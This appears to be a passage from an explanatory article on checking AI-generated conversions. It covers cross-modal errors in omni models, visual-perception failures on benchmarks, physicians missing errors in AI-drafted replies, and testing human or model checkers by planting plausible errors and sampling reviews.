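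The problem also affects sound. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (November 2026), Cho and Park studied three models that accept both audio and images. They presented the same multiple-choice items in each medium and examined the models' internal state just before the answer. A few directions in that state predicted the answer, and others predicted whether the audio and the image would lead to different answers.

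When the researchers shifted the state along the answer directions for only one medium, the answers diverged. When they applied the same shift for both media, the answers mostly stayed in agreement. These models also contain directions that predict disagreement, but shifting the state along them had almost no effect on the answers.

Most users can't inspect a commercial model's internal state, but they can get a cruder warning by giving the checker the same content in two formats, such as a recording and a transcript. A person should review any item on which the two verdicts differ.

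Pictures remain difficult for the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, but 58% of the questions included a picture, so the imbalance is smaller than the 73% alone suggests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

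Kelly and colleagues' study found the types of error that matter for checking slides and infographics. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. In 40% of the failures that a judge examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A model that makes such errors could easily accept an infographic with six test-site icons instead of five.

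The test included only questions that some model had already failed, so error rates on ordinary pictures should be lower. Even on these questions, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A judge, Claude Fable 5.2, labeled the causes, but a second judge from another company assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions in fours and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

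Asking the same model several times and taking a vote only partly solves the problem. About half of the shortfall on this strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which a vote can't correct. A second model may fail on the same question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they had little trouble with the three similar ones.

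It is therefore better to avoid visual judgements where possible. If code drew the infographic, a program can count the icons in the file, but if an image model drew it, a person should count them.

### How many errors people catch

Human review is the usual fallback, but people often miss errors in a draft that reads well. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

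Editing a draft did not prove that a physician had checked it. Epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, which would be 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians for each draft. But 13 to 15 failed to fix the error properly, so 4 to 8 physicians per faulty draft changed something without properly fixing the error. Even so, 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

Requiring people to edit a converted draft doesn't ensure that they check it against the source. Draft One has an optional setting that requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, and moving words around counts as a change. An officer could meet the requirement without looking at the recording.

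Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap may be partly because a misheard word often produces an odd sentence, while a language model's errors usually fit the surrounding text.

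Specific questions probably help human reviewers as well as judges. A reviewer who is asked "Does the email say that Legal has approved the label?" will go back to the source, which they might otherwise never open.

### Testing a checker with planted errors

A team can find out what its checker catches, whether that is a person or a model, by planting errors and counting how many it finds:

1. Collect converted versions that a careful person has compared with their sources and found correct.
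2. Make copies with exactly one error each, covering every kind of error that matters. A person should write the errors, or a model other than the checker.
3. Confirm that each error is really there and that nothing else has changed. A fact that someone deleted from one place may survive in another.
4. Shuffle the correct and faulty versions and give them to the checker one at a time, without revealing how many contain errors.
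5. Count a detection only if the checker identifies the planted error.
6. Report the detection rate for each kind of error, together with the share of correct versions that the checker flagged.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the output format changes.

For the launch video, the planted errors could be:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | The first caption gives 18 May |
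| Invented content | The narrator adds that engineers have fixed the faults |
| Omission | The whole shot about the label is missing |
| Changed certainty | "Probably" is missing from the last sentence |
| Lost connection | "That's because" is missing from the second sentence |
| Wrong picture | Three of the five icons have a mark |
| Conflict between layers | The label has a green tick while the narrator says it has no approval |

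The planted errors have to be plausible. Axon's optional setting for police reports is a weak test because it plants obvious mistakes. One example in its guide is a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which an officer could notice and delete just by reading the draft, without comparing it with the recording.

Step 5 matters because a checker can flag a faulty version for the wrong reason. Fox and colleagues tested their fact-by-fact pipeline on real clinical notes that each had a verified omission. In about a quarter of the notes it flagged, the verified omission was not among the flagged facts. Counting flagged notes would have credited the pipeline with finding the omission in all of them. Some of the flags in that quarter may have been correct, but they don't show that the pipeline can find the known error.

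Fox and colleagues also tested two nearly identical prompts on 300 medical texts that physicians had labelled. Adding an instruction to check completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge flagged more texts overall without getting better at telling faulty ones from correct ones.

Small tests can also give too much confidence. A checker that misses 10% of wrong dates still has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 in a test of 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), and a perfect score on only five planted errors shows very little.

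The judge should come from a different model family than the generator, because related models may miss the same errors. This is a precaution, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the video study, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human annotators more often than the other two judges, even though it was checking claims from another Gemini model.

That result may understate how many unsupported claims Gemini 3 Flash misses, because Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello chose the claims for the human check so that the model had flagged about half of them. In one sample it missed none of the 46 unsupported claims, but that sample included only about 50 of the more than 11,000 claims it had passed. If 5% of all the claims it passed were unsupported, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08). The model could therefore be missing about as many errors as it finds. Planting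 errors would avoid this problem, because the team would know how many there were regardless of what the model flagged.

### Checking everything or only a sample

A full check of a 17-second video takes a few minutes, so there is no reason to check only part of it. Deciding how much to check is harder for a hospital. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 356 notes would take about 27 hours and all 7,545 about 566 hours, and listening to the recordings would take much longer.

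A sample can estimate how often errors occur, but it doesn't protect patients whose notes nobody checked. Suppose a random sample of 356 notes contained no dangerous errors. The true rate could still be around 0.8%, which would mean that about 60 of the 7,545 notes contained one. The estimate is also invalid if physicians choose which notes to evaluate, because they may pick the ones that already look odd.

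A clinician's signature on an AI-generated note doesn't guarantee that they checked all of it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of those who used scribes reported correcting nearly all of the generated documentation, while 16% reported correcting a tenth of it or less. Some of those who made few corrections may have had a better scribe, and others may have checked less carefully. The survey can't show which, because nobody compared the notes with the consultations.

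A reasonable compromise is to check every claim that could do serious harm if wrong, and only a sample of the rest. The harmful errors would involve allergies, doses and urgent referrals in a clinical note, and the new date, the missing approval and the condition for an online-only launch in the launch video. If the record has good links to the source, a person can check these claims in a fraction of the time a full check takes.

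A program can rank the remaining claims for review. In the video study, longer claims and claims that shared few nouns with the source were more likely to be unsupported, so a reviewer could start with those. Part of the sample should still be random, because this ranking would put a claim that differs from the source only by omitting "probably" near the bottom.

Checking a conversion sometimes takes more time than the conversion saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient portal that drafts replies for physicians, in which errors and unnecessary details could leave physicians with more editing. A physician should write a three-sentence reply without the AI draft if checking and correcting the draft would take longer.
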